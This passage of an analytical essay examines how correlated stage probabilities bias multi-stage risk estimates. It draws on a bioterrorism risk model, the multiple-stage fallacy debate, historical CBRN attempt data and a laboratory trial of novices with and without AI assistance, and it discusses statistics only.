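Nobody has data showing that Righetti's figure should be 50% rather than 30% or 80%. Adjusting by judgement also lets an analyst move an estimate towards whatever answer seems reasonable. THERP makes the judgement more orderly, but someone still has to choose the level of dependence, and THERP's numerical values also began as judgements.

But an analyst who makes no adjustment is also choosing a value for *d*, namely zero. Here, that means assuming that people who pass a stage that stops 99 in 100 are no better than average at the next one. There is no data for that either, and it is a poor guess, since skill and persistence plausibly help at both stages, while traits that help at one and hurt at the other are harder to think of. Zero is therefore close to the bottom of the plausible range, and an analyst who wants a best estimate should adjust upward,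 even if the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

This uncertainty matters more when there are more stages. A single adjustment from a starting point of 20% can raise the result at most fivefold, which is small next to the hundredfold range Righetti gives for how often people would attempt an attack. With five stages, raising each of the last four by a factor of 2.5 would multiply the estimate by 39. An analyst with many stages therefore needs much better grounds for each adjustment, but would also make a much larger error by ignoring dependence.

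Righetti left out a correlation parameter to keep the model transparent, but including one would probably have made it more transparent. If the tables had listed the original 20%, a *d* of 0.375 and the resulting 50%, readers could have set *d* to zero or doubled it and seen how the risk changed. The conflicting figures would also have been easier to spot.

A reader can also test the 50% figure by working out what mix of people would produce it. Suppose 2% of STEM graduates are exceptionally able, with a 25% chance of passing the laboratory stage and an 80% chance of passing the operational one. The others have chances of 0.5% and 19%. The averages are then about 1% and 20%, as in Righetti's estimates, and about 50% of those who pass the laboratory stage also pass the operational one. Here the able group is 50 times as likely as everyone else to pass the laboratory stage. Someone who finds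 that gap implausibly large has a reason to prefer a figure below 50%, unless a different mix would produce 50% with smaller differences.

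## Modelling the differences between actors

An expert estimating the chance of success at a late stage has to imagine which actors would have reached it. An analyst can calculate this instead by modelling how ability varies across the population, working out each actor's chance of completing the whole pathway, and only then averaging across actors. The conditional stage probabilities are calculated rather than guessed, but the analyst still has to specify how much actors differ.

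Let *t* be a trait such as skill, and let *p*₁(*t*) be the chance that an actor with that much of the trait passes the first stage, *p*₂(*t*) the chance at the second, and so on. If luck at one stage has no bearing on luck at another, then for three stages

pathway probability = average over all actors of *p*₁(*t*) × *p*₂(*t*) × *p*₃(*t*)

Multiplying the average stage probabilities does the same two operations in the opposite order, first averaging each stage's probability over all actors and then multiplying the averages.

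### The direction of the error

An inequality named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev shows which order gives the larger answer. Pick two actors at random, with traits *t* and *s*, and consider

[*p*₁(*t*) − *p*₁(*s*)] × [*p*₂(*t*) − *p*₂(*s*)]

If both chances of success rise with the trait, then in any pair of actors, the one with more of it is at least as likely to succeed at each stage. The two brackets therefore never have opposite signs, so their product and its average over all pairs are never negative.

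Multiplying out gives four terms. Two of them, *p*₁(*t*)*p*₂(*t*) and *p*₁(*s*)*p*₂(*s*), each concern one actor, and each averages to the probability of passing both stages. The other two combine one actor's chance at the first stage with the other actor's chance at the second. Because the two actors are unrelated, each of these averages to the product of the average stage probabilities. So

2 × (probability of passing both) − 2 × (product of the averages) ≥ 0

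and the true probability is at least the product. To add a third stage, treat the first two as a single stage. The chance of passing it also rises with the trait, so the same argument applies again, and it works for any number of stages.

The conditions are weak. The chances needn't rise at the same rate, and the analyst needn't know how the trait varies across the population or be able to measure it. The result also holds for several traits at once if none of them lowers the chance of success at any stage and they are unrelated to one another. But the inequality gives the direction of the error, not its size.

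If a trait helps at one stage and hurts at another, the brackets have opposite signs and the inequality reverses, so multiplying the averages gives too high an answer. If there are more than two stages and the trait helps at some and hurts at others, the answer can be too high or too low. Persistence could be such a trait, because an actor who keeps trying has more chances to succeed but also gives the police longer to notice.

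### Persistence

Several experts told Righetti that a model should allow for repeated attempts. Over time actors may become more skilled, but they may also become discouraged, run out of money or get arrested. The shared factor here is how long an actor would keep going.

Righetti estimated this from case studies of 27 terrorist plots and the survey by Williams and colleagues, and used data on diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses as a sanity check. Of the people who put in at least a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for 12 and 4% for 24, so the number still trying roughly halves each time the duration doubles.

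There is little evidence on how long plotters persist. At least 3 of the 13 plots involving unconventional weapons lasted a year, compared with 1 of the 14 plots by lone attackers, who mostly used explosives. A plot that someone gives up after a month may never enter a database, which makes plotters look more persistent than they are. Many of the recorded plots ended with an arrest, which makes plotters look less persistent. Righetti's 90% range for the share of plotters who last a year is 2% to 30%.

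Survey respondents also estimated how likely STEM graduates would be to pass the laboratory stage after a given length of effort. The median estimates were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. The table below combines these estimates with the persistence figures, assuming that nobody succeeds in under three months.

| Effort before giving up | Share of actors | Chance of passing the laboratory stage | Share of those who pass |
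|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 29% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 58% |

The overall success rate is just under 1%, in line with Righetti's estimate for graduates. Actors who would last a year are 8% of the population but account for 58% of the successes on these rounded figures, and 63% in Righetti's own calculation. The overall rate depends heavily on how quickly people give up, and would be 0.4% at the least persistent end of Righetti's range and 2.6% at the most persistent.

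Now suppose the only thing that matters after the laboratory stage is avoiding arrest. Righetti cites data on lone attackers in which 80% went more than a year between their first preparatory act and their arrest. If the risk of arrest is constant over time, about 95% of all actors would stay free for as long as they kept trying, but only 85% of those who pass the laboratory stage would, because they take longer. The dependence factor is 0.89, so multiplying the averages slightly overstates the risk. For terrorist groups, only half of which lasted more than a year, the same calculation gives 0.69. Neither figure is reliable because, as Righetti points out, it is unclear how much illegal activity the attackers engaged in during that time.

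But persistence probably helps outside the laboratory as well. Suppose that, leaving arrest aside, actors who would last a year have a 50% chance at the operational stage, those who would last six to twelve months have 35%, and everyone else has 16%. The average is then 20%, the starting figure Righetti used for novices, and the rate among people who pass the laboratory stage is 41%, which gives a dependence factor of 2.0. Adding the risk of arrest lowers the factor to 1.8 for lone attackers and to 1.4 for groups, whose risk is higher. These operational chances are invented, but they suggest that exposure to the police would have to be much more dangerous than the data imply to cancel even a moderate benefit from persistence.

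Righetti uses persistence only to estimate laboratory success and relies on judgement for the operational stage. A model that included persistence in both stages would replace part of that judgement with a calculation, although the analyst would still need to estimate how much persistence helps at the operational stage.

### When nobody can measure the trait

For most traits there isn't even a rough survey, so an analyst has to assume some spread of ability and see what follows. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which describes quantities that lie between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Suppose each actor has the same personal chance *x* at every stage, and *x* varies across actors as Beta(*a*, *b*). The share of actors with a chance near *x* is then proportional to

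*x*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1)

and the average chance is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

When the actors attempt a stage, a fraction *x* of those with chance *x* get through. The mix of those who remain is therefore the old mix multiplied by *x*, which raises the first exponent by 1 and gives Beta(*a* + 1, *b*). Each further stage raises it by 1 again, so after *k* successes the chance of passing the next stage is

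(*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *k*)

The correlation between success at any two stages is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), so an analyst can choose an average and a correlation and solve for *a* and *b*. For four stages that each average 20%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Chance at stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Pathway probability | Dependence factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.16% | 1 |
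| 0.05 | 20% | 24% | 28% | 31% | 0.41% | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 36% | 47% | 54% | 1.8% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 73% | 80% | 7.0% | 44 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to detect in a study of a few hundred people, but it still multiplies the estimate by 2.6. The differences between actors are fairly modest at this level, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points around the average success chance of 20%. At a correlation of 0.5, most actors have almost no chance of success and a few are nearly certain to succeed.

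The beta distribution is convenient, but nobody has shown that it describes attackers correctly, and the choice of distribution affects the estimate. The earlier example of strong and weak actors had an average success probability of 17% at each stage and a correlation of 0.31. A beta distribution with the same average and correlation gives a pathway probability of 4.1% for three stages, compared with 5.2% for the two types of actor. For five stages it gives 1.9%, compared with 3.3%. For twenty stages the beta distribution gives the higher probability, about 1 in 550 compared with 1 in 870.

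The very best actors cause the switch. Strong actors in the two-type example never have more than an 80% chance of success at a stage, whereas a beta distribution always includes a few actors whose chance is close to 100%, and after enough stages they are almost the only ones left. An analyst estimating a long pathway therefore needs to know how good the top fraction of a percent of actors are, but a trial with a few hundred participants would include very few of them.

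This seems to me the most serious objection to modelling ability directly, because distributions that fit the same data equally well can give very different answers. But with this approach the analyst at least has to state which distribution they assume, and can try several to see how much the answer changes.

### Small correlations between rare events

As the adjustment from 20% to 50% showed, the correlation coefficient can be small even when the dependence is strong. For two stages A and B with correlation *r*,

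P(B given A) = P(B) + *r* × √[P(B) × (1 − P(B))] × √[(1 − P(A))/P(A)]

The last factor is 1 if half the actors pass stage A, but about 10 if only 1% do. That is why Righetti's increase corresponds to a correlation of only 0.075. If 10% of people could pass the laboratory stage, the same correlation would raise the 20% only to 29%, and if half could, to 23%. If one person in a thousand could, a correlation of 0.075 would be impossible, because the maximum would be 0.063.

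An expert who thinks of 0.3 as a moderate correlation and 0.08 as a negligible one would therefore badly misjudge the dependence between stages. The dependence between underlying abilities is easier to describe. In a simple model, every person has a laboratory score and an operational score, both normally distributed, and passes a stage if the relevant score is above a cut-off. If the cut-offs let 1% of people pass the first stage and 20% pass the second, a correlation of about 0.32 between the scores gives those who pass the first stage a 50% chance of passing the second. On this scale, the adjustment assumes a moderate link between the two abilities.

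This construction is a copula, the device that Murray and colleagues suggested for dependence with no known cause. The calculation is routine. SAS's *Use the Cholesky transformation to correlate and uncorrelate variables* (2012) shows how to turn independent scores into correlated ones. Dorsch (2025), in *Correlated Sampling Made Easy*, explains how to convert such values to other continuous distributions. The analyst uses each value's cumulative distribution function to map it to a number between 0 and 1, then applies the inverse cumulative distribution function of the target distribution. For analysts who want to add a formal correlation parameter to the bioterrorism model, Righetti refers to the steps in Burgess (2022).

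To represent selection, an analyst has to simulate individual actors, or calculate the conditional probability first and put that into the model. Dorsch is concerned with the distributions that a Monte Carlo simulation samples from. In Righetti's model, those distributions represent uncertainty about a whole group's success rate, so correlating them would not represent selection. Sampling one expert at a time did not represent it in the cyber models either. If both rates have lognormal distributions with Righetti's published ranges, even a perfect correlation would leave the median number of capable graduates unchanged and raise the mean by a factor of only 1.9.

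### Actors grouped by training

A simpler way to model differences between actors is to divide the population into groups and give each group its own probabilities. Righetti uses three groups of people who could afford an attempt: about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others. Righetti grouped people by education because the literature on expertise discusses it and data on it are available, but notes that wealth or general capacity to get things done could be used instead.

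Each group also has its own rate of intent, the share of its members who would spend at least a month on an attempt in a given year. The central estimates are 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, 0.03 per million for graduates and 0.01 per million for the others. The shares below are calculated from the published counts and these rates. "Capable attempts" are attempts by people who could pass both the laboratory and the operational stage.

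| Group | Share of people | Share of those who could pass the laboratory stage | Share of those who could pass both | Share of all attempts | Share of capable attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.07% | 8% | 13% | 2% | 65% |
| STEM graduates | 9% | 61% | 58% | 23% | 30% |
| Others | 91% | 31% | 29% | 76% | 5% |

People without a science degree make about three quarters of the attempts but only one in twenty of the capable ones. Biology PhDs make a small share of the attempts but about two thirds of the capable ones. A safeguard that stopped half of the capable PhDs would therefore reduce the number of capable attempts by a third, while one that stopped half of the capable people without a science degree would reduce it by 2%. An analyst who used only averages could not detect this difference between the safeguards.

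The model has about 0.010 capable attempts a year, or a 1.0% yearly chance of an attack today. This is higher than the 0.15% chance of an epidemic because it is the chance of an attack. Replacing the three rates of intent with their average over all 220 million people, 0.012 per million, leaves the number of people who could succeed unchanged but lowers the yearly chance of an attack to 0.2%. Averaging intent separately from ability therefore makes the estimate too low by a factor of 4.9.

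The published counts for the three groups add up to 171,000 people who could pass both stages, but the published total is 89,000, perhaps because some of the figures are means and others medians. If we use the central success rates instead of the counts, biology PhDs account for 76% of capable attempts, and averaging intent causes an error of a factor of 6.5. The exact numbers therefore aren't reliable, but a very small group accounts for most of the risk in both calculations.

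Dividing people by education explains much less of the link between the two technical stages. With the published counts, applying the average operational success rate to everyone would understate the number who could pass both stages by only about 8%. PhDs do better at the operational stage, but they are a small share of those who pass the laboratory stage, and the other two groups have nearly the same operational rate. Most of the dependence between these stages must come from differences within each group, such as one graduate being more capable or determined than another. Dividing the population into groups accounts only for the selection due to differences between the groups, though an analyst may assume it accounts for all of it.

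Righetti also assumes that all three groups are equally persistent. The survey gives this some support, since experts' estimates of persistence differed only slightly between people with and without expertise. But Righetti notes that biology PhDs might try more times because they expect to succeed. If so, the model understates their share of the risk, since persistence would add to their advantages in skill and intent.

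### Whether capable people are more likely to try

The factor of 4.9 depends on the assumption that biology PhDs are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to make an attempt and thirty times as likely as everyone else.

Several of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that intent would differ between groups. There are two reasons to expect a higher rate among people with more expertise. People who work in the field know that such an attack is an option, and they can expect a better chance of success for less work. Someone who expects to need a year for a 1% chance is less likely to try than someone who expects to need three months for a 20% chance. Righetti applies similar reasoning to the AI scenario, doubling the rate of intent for graduates and others on the grounds that more people would try if they knew AI had made success much more likely.

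A few cases fit. Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, was an anthrax researcher, and Ted Kaczynski, who carried out a long series of mail bombings, had been a professor. In the weapons database mentioned earlier, Righetti found 13 cases involving biological agents other than toxins. The attacker's education was unknown in about half of them, and at least half of the rest, only three or four people, had a degree. Respondents to the survey by Williams and colleagues also expected intent to be much more common among experts, with central estimates of about 1 in 100,000 a year for experts and 1 in 10 million for non-experts. Righetti gives these answers little weight because some individual figures were absurdly high.

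The opposing evidence is mostly about violence in general. Research that Righetti cites describes terrorists as younger, poorer and less educated than average, and finds that lone attackers usually choose simple plots. Serial killers in one database had an average IQ of 94.5, a little below the US average of 98. Age matters because young people have less money. Righetti estimates that 60% of Americans could afford an attempt, but lowers this to 45% after adjusting for age. The adjustment gives only about half weight to the age profile of known terrorists, because Ivins and Kaczynski were both middle-aged during their attacks. In this estimate, intent and resources are negatively correlated, with a dependence factor of 0.75.

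Righetti acknowledges the finding that terrorists tend to be less educated, and leaves it to the estimate of intent to account for this. Yet the model's rates of intent rise steeply with education. The two may be consistent, because most terrorist attacks use methods that almost anyone could manage, so ability has little influence on whether an attack seems worth trying. Ability should matter much more for a weapon that very few people could make. People with a science doctorate may well be less violent than average and still make up a disproportionate share of those who would attempt to make one.

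The historical cases can't establish how strongly ability and intent are linked. Someone who tried for a month and got nowhere probably left no record, so the known plotters will look more capable than the whole group of people who tried. But careful people may have avoided detection, which would make the known plotters look less capable. I think a positive link between ability and intent is more likely than a negative one for weapons of this kind, but the tenfold difference between PhDs and graduates is little more than a guess.

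This guess affects the dependence factor between intent and ability. If biology PhDs were three times as likely to try as graduates, instead of ten times, the factor would be 2.7. If they were no more likely than graduates, it would be 2.1, because graduates would still be three times as likely to try as the others. If PhDs and graduates were both half as likely to try as everyone else, the factor would be 0.67, and using a single average rate would overstate the risk.

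The absolute level of intent is at least as uncertain. The rates above imply 0.6 attempts a year by STEM graduates alone, while an appendix to the same report gives about one every 25 years. Scaling all three rates down equally would reduce the risk in proportion but leave the dependence factor unchanged, because it depends only on how the groups compare.

Righetti applies a single rate of intent within each group, which assumes that graduates who could pass both stages are no more likely to try than those who could not. This is probably wrong if people judge their own chances at all well, and Righetti suggests that future work could link laboratory success and intent in a formal model. Such a link would be very hard to check against history, because only about 100,000 of the 20 million graduates could pass both stages. If they were twice as likely to try as Righetti assumes, capable attempts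 by graduates would double, but total attempts by graduates would rise by only 0.5%.

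## Estimating the pathway as a whole

Asking experts for conditional probabilities and modelling differences between actors both still split the pathway into stages. Some critics think using many stages is itself the problem, because even careful people who do this tend to get an answer that is too low. They would rather estimate the chance of the whole event directly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, called this error the multiple-stage fallacy in a Facebook post in early 2016. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and gets a tiny number. Yudkowsky advised never reasoning this way. His main example came from an election, though Mueller's twenty hurdles would be an obvious target for the same criticism.

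### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. The wiki page *multiple stage fallacy* on the Alignment Forum lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

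By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Two remaining stages at 50% each would leave a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably imagined the Trump of August 2015 facing the later stages, when he should have asked how a Trump who had already passed four would do.

The beta distribution from the previous section shows how much this could matter. Suppose Silver had been unsure how strong a candidate Trump was, and had assumed that Trump's chance of passing a stage was the same at all six and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. The average chance at each stage is still 50%, but the chance of passing all six is 1 in 7, or 14%, and after four successes the chance of passing the last two is 5 in 7, or 71%. The dependence factor is about 9. In May 2016 Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would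 have been appropriate, according to the extract in MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016).

Trump was one candidate, so in this calculation the analyst's belief about his strength changed, rather than the mix of candidates in a population. The algebra is the same in both cases.

The match with the market is partly luck, though. Traders in March knew more than just that Trump had passed four stages, including how he had passed them. Some of the rise also came from a change in his situation. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that once Trump had lasted until January, the party's nomination rules favoured him. The stages were still dependent, but passing one helped him directly as well as revealing his strength. This is also a single famous failure, so it can't show how often the method fails.

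### Faults that have nothing to do with dependence

Yudkowsky also pointed out that people avoid probabilities close to 100%. In March 2016 the market price implied about a 90% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Anyone who gave those two numbers without a market to cite would have sounded overconfident.

Reluctance to assign high probabilities would make an estimate too low even if the stages were independent. If an event has a 50% chance and an analyst splits it into twenty equal stages, each stage needs a probability of about 97%. An analyst who never goes above 90% will get at most about 12%. A sceptic who wants a lower answer can add more stages. Dependence makes the error larger, because few weak actors are left late in a long pathway, so the conditional probabilities there should be high.

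Yudkowsky also objects that the listed stages may not all be necessary, since there may be other ways to reach the outcome. An analyst who overlooks these mistakes the probability of one route for the probability of the outcome. The product of the stage probabilities may be a good estimate for that route and still be too low for all routes together.

Adding up routes can also go wrong. TFD's *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone slightly overestimates each of many alternatives and adds them to get a large total. If ten routes each have a 3% chance and someone estimates 5% for each, the total is 50% instead of 30%. This error is milder than the one from multiplying, because the total is too high by the same proportion as each part, however many routes there are, while in a product the proportional errors multiply.

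Dependence can also cause error when analysts add the chances of success by different routes. The sum is the exact chance of success by at least one route only if no actor could succeed by more than one. If the same 5% of actors could succeed by any of ten routes, the chance that an actor has some way to succeed is 5%, not the 50% that adding gives.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the estimate had not made the basic mistake. Every probability in it was conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong, as a footnote said. Kaufman also saw only one main route from freezing to revival, and thought the alternatives people had suggested were much less likely.

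Kaufman's first point is correct but limited. The chain rule is an identity, so a list of thirty stages gives the same answer as a list of three if the conditional probabilities are correct. Any error must come from those probabilities. However, Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb their implications, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

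A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how this could affect the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds of revival. An analyst can miss this shared factor even after labeling every input "conditional". Righetti tried to allow for the same thing by raising 20% to 50%.

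Kaufman defended the method in general by citing conversion funnels, in which a business estimates the share of people who will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. Kaufman said these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. Conversion funnels are a favourable case because a business can measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody has such counts for the late stages of an attack pathway.

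Better support comes from a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, whose comment on Kaufman's Facebook post was later quoted under Yudkowsky's. The commenter recalled that the top forecasters routinely broke questions into stages and were demonstrably good at predicting. So the method can work for skilled forecasters, at least on questions that get answered soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes.

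### Historical attempts

An obvious alternative to estimating each stage separately is to use the share of past attempts that succeeded. This rate already includes any dependence between the stages it covers, because the same people had to get through all of them.

Righetti takes counts from a database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the database.

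| Recorded attempts | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 263 | 581 | 45% |
| Lone actors | 21 | 82 | 26% |
| Biological agents | 26 | 130 | 20% |
| Lone actors seeking biological agents | 10 | 48 | 21% |

Righetti also cites an older count in which 8 of 14 terrorists interested in biological weapons acquired them.

With only 48 cases in the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 34%. Selection is a bigger problem. Everyone in the database had at least begun to consider such a weapon and had got far enough for a public source to mention it, so early failures are less likely to appear than successes.

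Many failures could be missing from the record. Public sources show about eight incidents involving the toxin ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year were pursuing it. If only one in thirty attempts of all kinds were recorded, and all the unrecorded ones failed, the 45% would fall to 1.5% and the 21% to 0.7%.

Missing failures don't distort the estimated number of successes if an analyst takes the number of attempts from the same database, because multiplying recorded attempts by the recorded success rate gives the recorded number of successes. The error arises when an analyst multiplies the 21% success rate by an estimate of attempts that includes unrecorded ones.

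The entries also count events rather than actors, so a persistent group can count many times. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025), a summary of the database by its makers, attributes 22 of the events in 1998 to a single group in China. The share of events that became attacks also varies by ideology, from 2 of 22 for right-wing actors to 22 of 22 for anti-abortion actors. Some anti-abortion plots very likely failed, so differences in what gets recorded presumably explain some of this variation.

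It is also unclear what counts as a success. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that a "plot" in the database can be as little as a group discussing the idea, "possession" means getting an agent without using it, and an "attack" means using one. Righetti describes the 263 successes as cases of obtaining a weapon, but they may be attacks, since Binder reports similar numbers of attacks and attempted attacks in a slightly later version of the database (284 of 593 events overall, and 28 of roughly 132 involving biological agents).

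On either reading, very few of these cases resemble a completed mass-casualty attack. Only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have killed anyone through the agent used, and known deaths over the 35 years total 546. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

The historical success rate for attacks that kill 10,000 people is therefore zero. But zero successes in 130 attempts involving biological agents is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Righetti's central figures imply that about 0.4% of attempts are by people who could pass both the laboratory and operational stages, and that fewer than 0.1% of attempts would cause an epidemic. Even if the implied epidemic rate were ten times too low, the chance of seeing no epidemic in 130 attempts would be more than one in three. An analyst can use the historical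 record to rule out very high estimates, but not to decide whether a dependence factor should be 1 or 10.

The record of known cases provides a slightly better check on how often people try. Righetti's rates of intent imply 0.6 attempts a year by STEM graduates, or about 18 in thirty years. Rose Hadshar, whose analysis Righetti draws on, compiled a separate database of known cases and found only about two STEM graduates over roughly that period who might have switched to an epidemic weapon. The model can be right only if most attempts leave no public trace. That is possible, given what the experts said about ricin, but it is a strong assumption.

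### Overall forecasts

Another option is to ask forecasters directly for the chance of an attack. Righetti asked the 11 reviewers for a quick overall estimate, then for an estimate of each parameter of the model, and then for a final overall estimate that could differ from the product. The instructions warned them about the multiple-stage fallacy. Several reviewers' final estimates differed from the product, but Righetti judged the model a good approximation of their overall views.

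This agreement is weak evidence that the stages were combined correctly, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and just seen the model's answer. Some also struggled with the exercise. One wrote that laboratory and operational success were "too intertwined" to condition one on the other, and another complained of losing track of their own opinion.

The larger survey by Williams and colleagues is a better comparison, because its respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. Their median estimate for the yearly risk of an epidemic was about 0.3%, and about 2% in the scenario closest to Righetti's AI one. Righetti's stage model gives 0.15% and 1.05%, about half as high. Yudkowsky would predict that a stage model gives lower estimates, but Righetti suggests the gap arises because the survey question also covered laboratory accidents. Either way, a factor of two is small compared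 with Righetti's own range for the present risk, whose upper end is 70 times its lower end.

The two approaches differ much more within the laboratory stage. Righetti multiplied error rates over 100 separate actions and got a 0.02% chance of success for novices, whereas survey answers about the whole stage gave about 1% for STEM graduates. The error rates came from other fields, so multiplication may not be the only cause of the difference. But in the earlier calculation, a moderate spread in skill raised the 0.02% to 0.84%, which suggests that ignoring differences between people could account for most of the gap.

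The event in a forecast of a whole attack may be vaguely defined, and there may never be an outcome to check the forecast against. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. According to Binder, Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of such attacks in 2007, so the event happened under a loose definition, but not if the experts meant an attack with thousands of deaths. A forecaster may also be multiplying rough stage probabilities in their head, which leaves the same mistakes in the estimate but hides them from everyone else.

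### Trials of complete workflows

The remaining option is to have people attempt a harmless version of the whole task. If the same participants go through every step, the share who finish directly estimates the probability of completing that sequence, with no assumption about dependence between steps.

Righetti's AI threshold refers to a trial of this kind, in which 100 STEM graduates, with or without current AI, would have three months to complete an entire laboratory project. If 50 of them worked without AI and 1% of graduates could succeed unaided, there would be a 60% chance that none of the 50 finished. If AI raised the rate to 11%, five or six of the other 50 would be expected to finish. Such a trial could therefore detect a large effect of AI but would provide little information about the starting level of risk. The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which nine of 153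 novices finished, had much the same limitation.

No trial can include intent, evading the police or the attack itself, so even a complete laboratory result has to be combined with other estimates. An analyst still needs stages, but can use fewer of them by treating consecutive steps as one stage when a trial or a set of cases covers them all. Each merger leaves one fewer conditional probability to guess, but it also hides which step stops the most people.

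## Evidence on how strongly stage successes go together

The dependence factors so far have come from judgement or from invented mixes of strong and weak actors. Their true size depends on how much success reflects a person's lasting traits rather than luck. Measuring this requires watching the same people attempt several stages, which researchers have rarely done. The best evidence comes from the laboratory trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues.

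### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most participants were science undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

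Participants worked alone and without instruction. They had to find their own protocols and work out which of the laboratory's supplies they needed. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Participants had five tasks: a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid, three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus), and a final measurement task. The core tasks represent the main technical steps of a larger project, which would fail if any one of them failed. Participants could attempt a task more than once.

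Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone randomised.

### Completions compared with independence

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes success at all three core tasks as "a product of the probability of success for each task". That is correct if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier tasks. But the summary's success rates are for everyone in each group, and multiplying them gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, well below the actual 6.6% and 5.2%.

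The pass counts in the table below follow from the published rates and ratios. The expected numbers are new calculations from those counts. The last two columns cover the 128 participants who attended almost the whole time.

| | Internet, all | AI, all | Internet, full attendance | AI, full attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 | 64 | 64 |
| Passed cell culture | 42 | 53 | 40 | 51 |
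| Passed cloning | 14 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Passed virus production | 9 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Passed all three | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected to pass all three, if independent | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Expected to pass the last two, if independent | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Across all participants, 2.4 completers in total would be expected if stage successes were independent. There were nine, which gives a dependence factor of 3.7. This factor overstates the role of ability because participants could start virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Anyone who failed at cell culture was therefore also counted as failing at virus production, regardless of their skill at it. Even if everyone were equally skilled, this rule would produce more completers than multiplying the stage success rates would predict.

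Comparing only the last two tasks, cloning and virus production, removes this effect. If everyone who passed virus production had already passed cell culture, the people who passed the last two tasks are the same people who passed all three. If the last two tasks were independent, we would expect 14 × 9/76 = 1.7 people to pass both in the internet group and 12 × 14/77 = 2.2 in the AI group, or 3.8 in total. The actual number was nine, which gives a dependence factor of 2.3. The chance of nine or more people passing both under independence is only about 1 in 230.

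The result depends a little on how strict the rule was. Hong and colleagues write in one place that participants needed "cell culture success" and in another that they needed "successful maintenance" of cells. The cell culture task also had an easier milestone, which 49 people in the internet group and 58 in the AI group reached. If that milestone was enough, a few people may have passed cloning and virus production without fully passing cell culture. More than nine people would then have passed both tasks, so a looser rule could only make the dependence between them stronger.

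With a strict rule, 9 of the 26 people who passed cloning also passed virus production (35%), compared with 14 of the 127 who did not pass cloning (11%). The overall pass rate for virus production was 15% (23 of 153). In the nuclear-safety formula described earlier, these rates correspond to a *d* of 0.23, between moderate and high dependence. In the model with a normally distributed score for each stage, they correspond to a correlation of about 0.45 between the scores.

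These estimates are imprecise, with rough 95% intervals of 1.4 to 3.3 for the dependence factor and about 0.15 to 0.7 for the correlation between scores. Most of the evidence comes from the internet group, where chance alone would produce five or more completers less than 1% of the time. In the AI group, chance would produce four or more about 14% of the time. The difference might mean that AI weakens the link between tasks, but nine completers across the two groups are far too few to show it.

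### Dropping out

Some of the dependence could come from people who left the trial early. Someone who stops coming in the second week fails every remaining task, so failures would go together even if skill had no effect.

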